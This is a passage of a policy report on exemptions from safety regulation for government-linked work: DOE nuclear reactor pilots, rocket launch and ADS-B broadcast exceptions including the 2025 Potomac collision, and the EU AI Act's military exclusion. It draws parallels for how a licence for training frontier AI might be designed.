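Executive Order 14301 set a goal of three reactors reaching criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance noted that in late 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright thought perhaps only one or two would meet that deadline. Four reactors met it, and a fifth reached criticality in August.

| Reactor | Company | Programme | Site | Criticality in 2026 |
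| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Pilot | Idaho National Laboratory | June 4 |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Pilot | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | June 18 or 22 |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Launch Pad | Idaho National Laboratory | June 30 |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | Pilot | Idaho National Laboratory | July 4 |
| Groves | Oklo | Pilot | Lockhart, Texas | August 5 |

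The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline* gives June 18 as the date for Valar, while Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) gives June 22. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) announced the Oklo result.

The Department declared the goal met on July 1, but Nuclear News pointed out that Deployable was not in the pilot programme, so only two pilot reactors had started by then. Aalo's became the third at 12:20 a.m. on July 4, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). On a stricter reading, the Department missed the goal, because only one of the reactors started by the deadline, Valar's, was outside the national laboratories. The order created the pilot programme for reactors outside the laboratories,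 and the Department of Energy's programme page also describes the goal as three reactors outside them.

All four were "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction runs at such a low level that the reactor produces almost no heat. Such a test confirms the designers' calculations about the fuel and the core but reveals little about how the reactor will behave at full power, when cooling becomes essential and radioactive material builds up in the fuel.

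### Speed compared with ordinary licensing

Kairos Power took Hermes, its test reactor in Tennessee, through ordinary licensing. It applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction permit in September 2021, received it in December 2023, and still needed a second licence to operate the reactor. By comparison, Aalo reached criticality eight months after breaking ground, and Deployable did so roughly 150 days after starting its project. Kathryn Huff, who led the Department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that a research reactor typically takes at least two years to build.

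Among the programme's supporters, Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the clean-energy group ClearPath, concluded that programmes led by private industry and enabled by government are the fastest way from design to demonstration. The Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) blames delays on the ordinary licensing process, because regulators designed it for large water-cooled reactors and developers of other types had to ask for exceptions, which took too long.

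The programme also used underused expertise. Idaho National Laboratory is mainly responsible for building and testing new reactor designs, but according to the order it stopped building new reactors in the 1970s. About 30 Department of Energy experts reviewed the pilot designs, with around a dozen on loan from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Department also brought 17 people from its environmental clean-up office into the readiness reviews.

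The exemption probably saved a lot of time, but the comparison with Hermes exaggerates how much. Kairos designed Hermes to produce 35 megawatts of heat, while Aalo's first reactor produced practically none. The pilot companies also had a presidential deadline and the attention of the Energy Secretary. Even so, only four of the eleven pilot projects had reached criticality by early August. Radiant, which had expected in February to start up that summer, was still loading fuel in December.

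Ordinary licensing is also getting faster. Executive Order 14300, signed the same day as the others, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors. In July 2026 the commission proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

### The rewritten safety rules

The Energy Department governs its reactors partly through federal regulations, which it can change only after public notice and comment, and partly through internal "orders", which it can change on its own. In the second half of 2025 it rewrote more than a dozen of these orders for the new reactors and gave them to the companies but not to the public. Brumfiel obtained copies and found that the Department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text.

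Some of the cuts changed what companies had to do:

- Operators no longer had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle that requires them to go below the legal limit where they can.
- Companies no longer had to assign an engineer to each critical safety system.
- The old rules prohibited most radioactive discharges into public sewers. The new ones said that companies "should" avoid them.
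- A single order of 23 pages replaced more than 500 pages on security, including detailed rules on firearms training and guards' working hours.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the nuclear industry, said the administration was "taking a wrecking ball" to safety oversight. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until Trump dismissed him in 2025, objected mainly to the secrecy, which he thought would damage public trust. He also doubted that shorter rules would speed up reviews, because the detailed ones had made clear to contractors how to comply. Huff shared his concern about secrecy but thought the radiation principle was worth reconsidering because regulators had often applied it too strictly.

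The Energy Department replied that it had shared early copies of the orders as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the copies were marked "Approved" and not marked as drafts. The Department had published the orders by late February 2026. In April it argued that its process remained fundamentally similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, and that it had removed only details of how to meet the standards, such as fitness tests for guards. That is a fair defence of some of the security cuts, but it doesn't explain the change on sewer discharges, which weakened the standard itself.

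Tison Campbell, a lawyer formerly at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Brumfiel that companies following the looser orders might break other laws, such as the Clean Water Act. The 1984 ruling on the Y-12 weapons plant suggests that a nuclear licensing exemption would not protect them if they did.

The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. Executive Order 14301 gives each applicant a team to speed up its application. The team includes offices with the power to "deconflict, oppose, or approve" the application, and its members report directly to the Energy Secretary, whom the president told to approve at least three reactors. The old Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is unlikely to provide independent oversight, because it oversees defence facilities and the pilot reactors officially exist for research.

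In November 2026, the House of Representatives passed a modest remedy, H.R. 9084, one of six nuclear bills listed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. The bill would give the Department 72 hours to announce changes to safety standards, approvals of safety analyses and agreements authorizing reactors, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Finds Its Fast Lane for Nuclear Legislation* (2026). The Department would also have to publish the safety analyses, except for commercially sensitive, classified and certain other controlled information. The bill would let outsiders see more of what the Department had approved but would not give them the power to stop it.

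### The Army's reactors

Executive Order 14299 also required the Army to start operating a reactor at a domestic base by September 30, 2028, and to act as that reactor's regulator. In October 2025 the Army launched the Janus programme to build very small reactors for its bases. Companies will own and operate the reactors. The legal basis is the 1954 Act's provision on reactors for military purposes, which fits a power plant for a base better than the research label fits a commercial prototype.

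The Army's arrangements are less developed than the Energy Department's. In December 2025, Groom wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still working to understand the Army's regulatory process "as it evolves".

Military orders can help a company commercially long before it has a civilian licence. The government has selected Radiant's technology for military bases, and Radiant intends to sell the same design commercially. Antares plans to put its reactors on bases in 2028. Each company would gain income and operating experience from this exempt work, which it could use to improve the product it sells to other customers. An AI company might benefit from a defence contract in the same way.

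### What a company needs before it can sell power

A company that wants to build reactors for ordinary commercial customers still needs a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance considers it unresolved whether a company can sell electricity from a test reactor that the Energy Department authorized, though some developers may expect to. The Atomic Energy Act has its own rules for such sales, and government accounting law may restrict how the Department shares the income.

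Aalo plans a second reactor at its Idaho site to power a data centre there in 2027. Executive Order 14299 encourages reactors for AI infrastructure on Energy Department land, while Executive Order 14301 claims authority only over reactors that produce no commercial power. Whether Aalo's plan fits both orders may depend on who owns the data centre and who pays for the electricity.

The exempt tests also make the later licence easier to get. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished a rule that lets applicants use data from Energy Department and military reactor projects, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still show that they comply with the commission's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one.

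The regulator's ability to check those claims depends partly on the companies. Its licensing staff have no authority over the Energy Department's reviews. They may observe only when a company asks them to, and the Department cannot show them a company's documents without the company's approval, as Groom explained. The regulator is also short-staffed. Representative Kathy Castor, who introduced H.R. 9084, said it had lost nearly 500 professional staff in two years, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, from the Office of Rep. Scott Peters.

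In October 2025 the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that, when licensing designs the Department had already tested, the Commission would concentrate on new issues, such as design changes, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed in the DOE review". A safety judgement that the Department reached in 45 days could then carry over into a forty-year commercial licence.

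## Government exemptions from civil aviation and rocket launch rules

Congress made the exemption for rocket launches narrower than the one for nuclear contracts, basing it on who carries out the launch rather than whom the company works for. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies the launch exemption. It also administers an exception that lets government aircraft stop broadcasting their position on sensitive missions. Each agency decides which of its missions are sensitive. Army helicopters around Washington came to fly without broadcasting most of the time.

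### Rocket launches that need no licence

An American company needs an FAA licence to launch a rocket or bring a spacecraft back to Earth. The FAA considers whether the flight would endanger people and property, and whether it conflicts with national security or foreign policy. It normally has 180 days to decide. The FAA licence is the main approval a company needs because section 50919 of title 51 of the U.S. Code, with limited exceptions, bars other executive agencies from requiring their own launch licences.

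Subsection (g) of the same section excludes any launch, re-entry or other space activity "the Government carries out for the Government". Ground Based Space Matters' *Unlicensed Government Launches* (2016), a post on a space law blog, reads this as requiring the government both to be the launch operator and to launch for itself, so a government payload alone does not exempt a launch.

| Launch | Who carries it out | For whom | Does the exclusion apply? |
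| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA launches its own Moon rocket | Government | Government | Yes |
| A company sells the Space Force a launch for a satellite | Company | Government | No |
| A company flies NASA astronauts to the space station | Company | Government | No |
| An agency launches a company's satellite | Government | Company | No |

In 2015, Congress added a rule that carrying a government astronaut on a licensed vehicle does not count as an activity the government carries out for itself.

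Contractors can work on an exempt launch. Companies built the Space Shuttle and did much of the work to prepare it for flight, but NASA ran the launches, so the launches needed no licence. It is harder to tell whether a launch is exempt when a company's staff operate the rocket under close government direction, because the statute does not define "carries out". An agency could probably avoid licensing by taking formal charge of such a launch, but it would then be responsible for the safety of the flight.

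This wording is much narrower for companies than the nuclear exemption. Suppose an AI company trains a frontier model for the air force, on its own computers and with its own staff. The company would need a licence under a rule modelled on the launch law, even if the air force paid for everything, whereas the contract could exempt the same training run under a rule modelled on the 1954 nuclear law. An agency that trained the model itself would not need a licence under either rule.

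NASA's exempt launches sometimes stopped, even though no licensing agency ordered the pauses. The Shuttle accidents of 1986 and 2003 killed fourteen astronauts in total, and the fleet stayed on the ground for more than two years after each one.

### The position broadcast and the 2019 exception

The Army certifies and maintains its helicopters under its own regulations, but they share airspace with airliners, so the FAA's traffic rules apply to them too. One of those rules, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010), required aircraft in the busiest airspace to carry a transmitter called ADS-B Out by January 1, 2020. The transmitter broadcasts the aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed about once a second. A separate receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the aircraft that are broadcasting nearby, but the FAA did not require it. Air traffic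 controllers can also follow an aircraft by radar, using replies from its transponder.

The Defense Department warned in 2007 that the broadcasts would create a security problem, but the FAA included no security exception in 2010 and required every aircraft with the equipment to transmit at all times. Cheap receivers and flight-tracking websites then made it easy for anyone to follow a military or police aircraft live.

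In July 2019 the FAA published an exception in the Federal Register (2019) that took effect the same day. It did not seek public comment first because it thought a long public process would draw attention to the vulnerability. Federal, state and local agencies may now switch off the broadcast on sensitive defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement missions if transmitting could compromise the mission or endanger people. Contractors' flights supporting such missions also qualify. The exception therefore depends on the purpose of the flight, unlike the launch exclusion, which depends on the operator.

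The FAA defers to each agency on whether a mission qualifies. The highest level of the agency asks once for permission covering broad types of mission, and the agency then needs no approval for individual flights. The FAA checks the aircraft's equipment and whether controllers can handle the flights safely, and it can change the permission if safety suffers.

The FAA had considered three alternatives:

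- It could have hidden the aircraft's identity while still broadcasting its position. Security agencies objected that observers would recognise many flights from their routes.
- It could have encrypted the signal, but no suitable system existed.
- It could have made agencies apply for individual exemptions, which would have required 120 days' notice and the publication of some details.

Individual exemptions would have been slow, but they would have left a record of who was using the exception and why. The FAA instead relied on an expectation that agencies would not use the exception routinely, and cited that expectation when it concluded that the exception would not reduce the benefits of the broadcasting system. At the time, the FAA kept no data on how many flights already had permission not to broadcast.

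### How often the Army switched the broadcast off

In June 2023 the Defense Department told Eleanor Holmes Norton, Washington's delegate in Congress, that two helicopter units in the region flew "100 percent of their missions with the ADS-B off". The units were the Army Aviation Brigade at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and the Marine squadron that carries the president. Senator Maria Cantwell quoted this figure in a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The DOD helicopter involved in January’s fatal DCA accident was not transmitting*. She had also heard of military aircraft flying without broadcasting ADS-B over funerals at Arlington Cemetery and at a university recruiting event.

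The Army's account was less clear. Brigadier General Matthew Braman, its director of aviation, told senators in February 2025 that the exception should not be used for routine flights. Senators Ted Cruz and Jerry Moran pointed out the apparent contradiction in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). They asked whether "missions" included training flights, and complained that after a month the Army still had not told them how often it switched the broadcast off.

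A public hearing that summer provided a partial answer. Before 2025, Black Hawk helicopters of the brigade's 12th Aviation Battalion had the broadcast switched on for about 20% of their flights, according to AIN's *NTSB Hearing* (2025), a report from an aviation news service. The brigade's policy was to switch it off for anything related to the mission, including flying near a mission route or location. The two figures may differ because one counts missions and the other counts all flights, but neither is consistent with rare use of the exemption.

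Even 20% may be too high. McKenny (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported that, without the Army knowing, eight of the battalion's helicopters had not broadcast since at least 2023 because of an incorrect transponder setting.

Some of the overuse came from how the Army organised its flights. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that crews combined ordinary routes with practice landings at sensitive sites, and that an Army memo from August 2024 required them to leave the broadcast off for the whole flight. Brigade procedures also barred them from changing the transponder's mode in the air. The commander said this took too much of a pilot's attention, although it required only two button presses according to the helicopter's manual.

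After the collision, the Army began to separate ordinary training from rehearsals of classified missions. Braman said that on flights that did not go to a sensitive site, the broadcast "should 100% be on". The Army made this change within about three months, which suggests that many of the earlier flights did not need the exception.

The exception became routine without requiring anyone to break a rule. The Army chose which flights qualified and had good reason to put secrecy first, while other people in the air bore much of the risk. Rick Dressler, who manages air ambulance helicopters in the area, told the hearing that his pilots' traffic displays were useless against aircraft that did not broadcast. An AI agency that could label its own training runs as sensitive would have a similar incentive to apply the label broadly. Outsiders would find this harder to notice because training runs,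 unlike aircraft, do not appear on radar.

### The collision of January 29, 2025

That evening an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River for a pilot's annual evaluation, and its crew was using night vision goggles. American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, at a height of around 278 feet, killing all 64 people on the plane and all three in the helicopter.

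AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, began its statement of probable cause with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. The board's chairwoman, Homendy, told Congress that a helicopter over the river's east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have only about 75 feet of separation from a plane approaching runway 33 (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026).

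The FAA had plenty of warning. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and planes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The FAA's own rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any such reviews for Washington.

Several things then went wrong on the night:

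- One controller was directing both helicopters and planes, up to twelve aircraft at once, although enough staff were present to divide the work.
- The controller relied on the helicopter crew to see the airliner and keep clear of it. The crew twice reported having it in sight, but probably never identified the right aircraft as a threat.
- A brief press of a microphone button in the helicopter blocked most of the controller's instruction to pass behind the plane.
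- The helicopter's altimeter probably showed it about 100 feet lower than it was, so the crew may have thought they were within the route's height limit.

The NTSB concluded that the missing position broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, and a broadcast would barely have changed the timing of the controller's collision warning. The airliner had no ADS-B In, so its pilots could not have received the broadcast.

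The crew probably tried to start broadcasting about eight minutes before the collision by changing the transponder's mode, contrary to Army procedure, but the equipment had not worked for 730 days. The exception was therefore not the immediate reason the helicopter did not broadcast. It may have helped to hide the fault, because people have little reason to investigate when a helicopter that rarely broadcasts is not broadcasting.

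The exception matters more for preventing future collisions. In an NTSB simulation, a suitable ADS-B receiver would have first warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds for the system they had. Such receivers work best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, so each exempt flight reduces the protection they give airlines.

The Army did not compensate for the missing broadcasts with good oversight of its own. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticised the Army for having no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews routinely flew above the permitted height. The FAA had the data and the authority to move the route, but it did not act either. The collision is therefore weak evidence that the exception was deadly,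 though it is better evidence that neither agency was checking how the Army flew.

### Attempts to narrow the exception

In March 2025 the FAA required aircraft in the controlled airspace around Reagan National to broadcast their position, Daleo reported. Congress then put a weaker rule into the annual defence act for fiscal 2026. Military training flights near Washington would have to broadcast their position, but officials could grant waivers, including on national security grounds, according to FLYING. Broderick reported in *NTSB Chair Slams Proposed Military Training Waivers* that the NTSB strongly opposed the waiver.

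In December 2025 the U.S. Senate unanimously passed a stricter bill, the *Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act*. It would have excluded routine, unclassified and proficiency flights from the exception, along with flights carrying most officials below cabinet rank. Each agency would have had to give the FAA a quarterly list of its flights without the broadcast, including the place, time, duration and type of mission, with a classified annex where necessary. The FAA would have had to tell Congress if an agency used the exception five or more times in a month, a numerical threshold for "routine" that the FAA had not set in 2019.

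The House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The version published by the House Armed Services Committee, *ALERT Act*, protected "special missions", which it defined as Defense Department missions related to activities whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage to national security". Unclassified and proficiency flights were not protected. But officials use the same "serious damage" standard to classify information as secret, so the Defense Department would have kept much of its control over which flights qualified.

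Negotiators found the military terms harder to settle than the civilian ones. In *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, Walsh (2026) reported on November 18 that negotiators had agreed on the receivers but were still discussing military aircraft. Four congressional committees announced a complete agreement, called the ROTOR Act, on December 7.

The agreement removes routine flights, proficiency flights and the transport of other federal officials from the exception. The FAA would have a year to revise its regulations and its agreements with other agencies, and would have to review the exceptions annually. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) also lists yearly compliance reviews of the agencies that use the exceptions, audits of the FAA's oversight, and a report from Congress's auditors comparing use before and after the change.

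Special mission aircraft would keep an exception under the agreement (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Aircraft that must already broadcast would need receivers by the end of 2031, nearly seven years after the collision. Neither chamber had voted on the agreement when ABC News reported the announcement (*Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). Lawmakers expected to attach it to a year-end package, most likely a government funding bill due for a vote that week.

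## The military and national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company builds and runs them. Like the American exception for aircraft broadcasts, the exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, but EU lawmakers added the word "exclusively", which keeps many mixed-use systems under the Act.

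The AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024, regulates AI without a licensing regime. It treats AI mainly as a product, so most duties begin when someone sells, supplies or uses it. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must notify the Commission (the EU's executive), evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the Sanders and Casar bill would start to apply. A developer above that level must notify the Commission but does not need permission to continue training.

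The exclusion is evidence of how an exemption's wording separates government work from commercial work. It cannot show whether an exempt project would overtake companies that a regulator had stopped.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which has three parts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text. Under a competence clause, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect the member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" that a state entrusts with the work. This clause reflects Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

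A purpose clause excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An output clause also excludes systems that stay outside the EU if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. For example, the Act does not apply if an American contractor analyses satellite images in Virginia with a system it does not offer in Europe, and a European army uses the results only for defence.

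The words "where and in so far" allow the Act to cover some uses of a system and not others. The purpose clause also applies to systems used "with or without modification", so an army can use an ordinary commercial product without bringing that use under the Act. Like the competence clause, it applies regardless of the type of entity involved, so the exclusion also covers contractors' work, such as running a surveillance system for an intelligence service.

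Recital 24, a passage in the Act's preamble that guides its interpretation, explains what happens when a system has several purposes or changes purpose. The table applies the text of *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, to five situations.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
| --- | --- |
| An army uses a drone-control system that a company built for it alone | No |
| A rescue agency borrows that system to look for flood victims | Yes, and the agency must make sure the system complies |
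| A company sells one face-recognition system to the police and an intelligence service | Yes, and the company must comply |
| The intelligence service uses that system to gather intelligence | Not to that use |
| An army adopts a translation system on sale to the public | Not to the army's use |

Even temporary civilian use brings a military AI system under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a rescue agency that wanted to use one would have to check beforehand that the system complied. That could be difficult, since the documents the agency needed might be classified.

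The guidelines also state that the Act always applies to law enforcement and to the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex. But the guidelines, which the Commission issued in February 2025, are non-binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively.

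Article 2(3) contains no procedure for claiming the exclusion, so a ministry or contractor does not have to apply or tell anyone that it is relying on it. A regulator that wanted to challenge its use would first have to discover the system and then dispute the system's purpose. American agencies, by contrast, had to ask the FAA once before they could switch off their broadcasts.

### Systems and models

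The purpose and output clauses cover "AI systems", while the Act's duties on general-purpose AI apply to "models". A model is the trained network. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that a model on its own lacks the user interface or other components that would make it usable as a system. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the network that produces its answers is a model.

The omission of models from the military exclusion looks deliberate, because two other exclusions in Article 2, for scientific research and for development before release, expressly cover "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a company that supplied a general-purpose model only to an army would still have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks.

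A court would probably hesitate to go that far. The competence clause limits the whole Act, including its rules on models, and it protects a state's security powers "in any event". The EU treaties also let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so a defence ministry could object to its contractor answering the Commission's questions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to decide whether to contest the ministry's objection.

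The wording of the military exclusion may also have an innocent explanation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them late and may simply have left the exclusion's older wording unchanged.

### A ministry that trains its own model

A defence ministry that trains a frontier model on its own computers, for use only by its own analysts, hardly needs the military exclusion to avoid the Act's duties on models. Those duties apply to providers that place a model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but the ministry sells nothing, so it can train a model of any size without telling the Commission.

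The analysts will use the model through a system. Under the Act, an organisation that builds a system for its own use puts that system into service. If it builds the system on its own model, Recital 97 also treats the model as placed on the market, except for some purely internal uses. If the system is exclusively military, the purpose clause excludes it from the Act, and the model probably does not come under the Act through the system either.

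If the ministry then lent the system to the tax office, the system would come under the Act, and under recital 97 the model behind it could too. If so, the ministry would have to give the Commission a risk assessment for a model it had trained in secret. It could avoid this by refusing to lend the system.

A law that required a licence to train AI could not simply copy Article 2(3), because that article's purpose clause covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not developing it. The AI Act doesn't need to mention development in that clause because Article 2(8) already excludes everyone's research and development before release. A ministry training its own system under a licensing law would need an exemption that expressly covered the training run, or would have to argue that the competence clause protected the run.

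### A company that supplies an army and the public

If a company trains one general-purpose model and sells access to both an army and the general public, it has placed the model on the market and has all the usual duties, regardless of the army contract. The army's military use of the model remains outside the Act.

Armies probably buy commercial models much more often than ministries train frontier models from scratch. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes how commercial models are coming into military use and argues that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from them. Under the EU's approach, an army that buys such a model at least gets one whose developer has had to assess its risks, though that assessment may reveal little about how the army plans to use it.

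If a licensing law used the same "exclusively" test, a training run that served both soldiers and banks would need a licence because part of its purpose was civilian. A company therefore could not avoid needing a licence by adding a military customer.

The company could still escape by first training a model under a contract for the army alone, then adapting it for the public a year later. Product rules like the AI Act's can deal with this because their duties begin when the model reaches the public. A training licence would come too late because the model would already be trained. A licensing law would therefore have to forbid civilian use of any model trained under the exemption until a regulator had approved it.

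The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a developer serving both civilian and military or national security customers would have to build at least two types of system to benefit from the exclusion, which might not be profitable. The argument is stronger for frontier models, because training a second one would presumably cost far more than complying with the Act, but it does not hold if a government pays for the second model.

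### The Court of Justice rulings of 2020

The Court of Justice faced a similar problem four years before the Act. British law allowed ministers to order telephone and internet companies to give intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications, such as who contacted whom and when. French and Belgian laws required companies to store such data. Campaign groups, including Privacy International in Britain and La Quadrature du Net in France, challenged these laws under the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on the confidentiality of communications.

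The governments replied that national security was outside EU law. Thirteen states intervened in support of the countries concerned, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*.

On October 6, 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in both cases that the directive applied. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it relied on two provisions of the directive. One excluded the state's own security activities, and the other set conditions under which states could pass laws restricting confidentiality, including for national security. The court reasoned that those conditions would have no practical effect if every law with a security purpose fell outside the directive. It added that the treaty article on national security "cannot invalidate that conclusion".

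The Court thus distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes companies do. The directive does not apply when an agency intercepts messages with its own equipment, though national law still binds the agency. If the agency orders a company to store or hand over data, EU law still applies to what the company does.

The Court of Justice has applied EU law to national security surveillance without forbidding all of it. In *Privacy International*, it barred governments from requiring companies to send data to intelligence agencies in a "general and indiscriminate" way. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it let governments order companies to store everyone's data for a limited period if the country faced a serious, genuine threat that was present or foreseeable. A court or independent body had to be able to review the order.

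### How far the rulings apply to AI

Article 2(3) excludes private companies that work for security agencies, but in 2020 the Court ruled that EU law still applies to private companies. Vogiatzoglou therefore writes that the exclusion arguably contradicts the case law. She treats that case law as part of the EU's primary law and so superior to the Act. If she is right, the Court could narrow the exclusion.

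There are good reasons to doubt that the Court's interpretation of the ePrivacy Directive would bring contractors under the AI Act. The directive assumed that some security measures fell within it, while the Act has no equivalent provision and expressly excludes military and national security work "regardless of the type of entity" doing it. The EU can also choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. To apply the Act to an intelligence contractor, the Court would probably have to strike out words that lawmakers deliberately included, which is a much bigger step than interpreting an ambiguous directive.

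The facts differ too. The telephone companies were acting under orders that affected their customers' privacy, whereas an AI company that signs a contract to train a military model has chosen the work, and the model may have no civilian users.

The rulings matter more for how courts read the exclusion. The Court interprets security exceptions strictly, which favours a demanding test for "exclusively" and may even favour the literal reading, under which models solely for military use are still subject to the Act's obligations for models. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including from terrorism. The European Commission uses that definition in its guidelines and notes that it does not cover road safety or the running of the courts.

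Data protection law is another constraint. Vogiatzoglou argues that it still applies to security work if the personal data came from private companies. This could matter for a frontier model, because developers commonly train on large collections of text that include personal information. A contractor outside the AI Act's scope might still have to justify its use of that data. A data protection authority could intervene over privacy, but it has no general power to judge whether a model is too dangerous to build.

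### How governments widened the exclusion

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. It had no exclusion for national security. In March 2022, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether the military exclusion would cover peacekeeping, conflict prevention or helping other countries fight terrorism, none of which necessarily involves lethal force.

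The member states' negotiating position of December 2022 extended the exclusion to defence and national security, regardless of who did the work. They had already tried to put a similar clause into a new ePrivacy law in 2021, soon after losing in court. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 limited the exclusion to military purposes. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the final text clearly followed the governments' position, according to *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024). Vogiatzoglou sees the wording as the latest step in a long dispute between the governments and the Court.

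Civil society groups feared that governments would stretch the exclusion to ordinary policing or border control, especially because member states share no definition of national security. The Court separates national security from public security partly by how serious and immediate a threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer cannot apply that test in advance, because nobody knows which threats a system will face. She also cites the scandal over Pegasus, a phone-hacking tool, as an example of governments invoking national security to avoid scrutiny.

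Others object to leaving military AI unregulated. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) warns that this could greatly increase geopolitical risks, and proposes a separate European agreement on military AI modelled on the Act's risk categories. The Tech Policy Press article *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes experts who worry about military systems moving into civilian use, where the Act applies but the systems' origins may be secret.

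Governments justify the exclusion in Recital 24 by arguing that international law is a better framework for military AI, especially where lethal force is involved, and that security agencies have their own operational needs and national rules. *First Analysis* accepts part of this reasoning because it holds that autonomous weapons need worldwide rules, not just European ones.

The reply is more convincing for weapons than for frontier models. The laws of war govern how armed forces fight, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check that new weapons are lawful. But each state reviews its own weapons, and a general-purpose model that writes software or summarises intelligence may never count as one. The constitutional argument is harder to answer, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Their governments were also unlikely to accept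 a law that let the Commission inspect their intelligence services.

### The amendments of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of changes to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026. It amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not Article 2(3).

The European Union has weakened the rules for military systems that move into civilian use by postponing the Act's main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those for policing and border control. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Until then, a former military system is subject to the Act's outright prohibitions and some lighter duties, but not to the high-risk requirements.

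The changes also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a company claimed that one of its systems was exclusively military, the AI Office would often have to test the claim.

### Comparable clauses outside the United States

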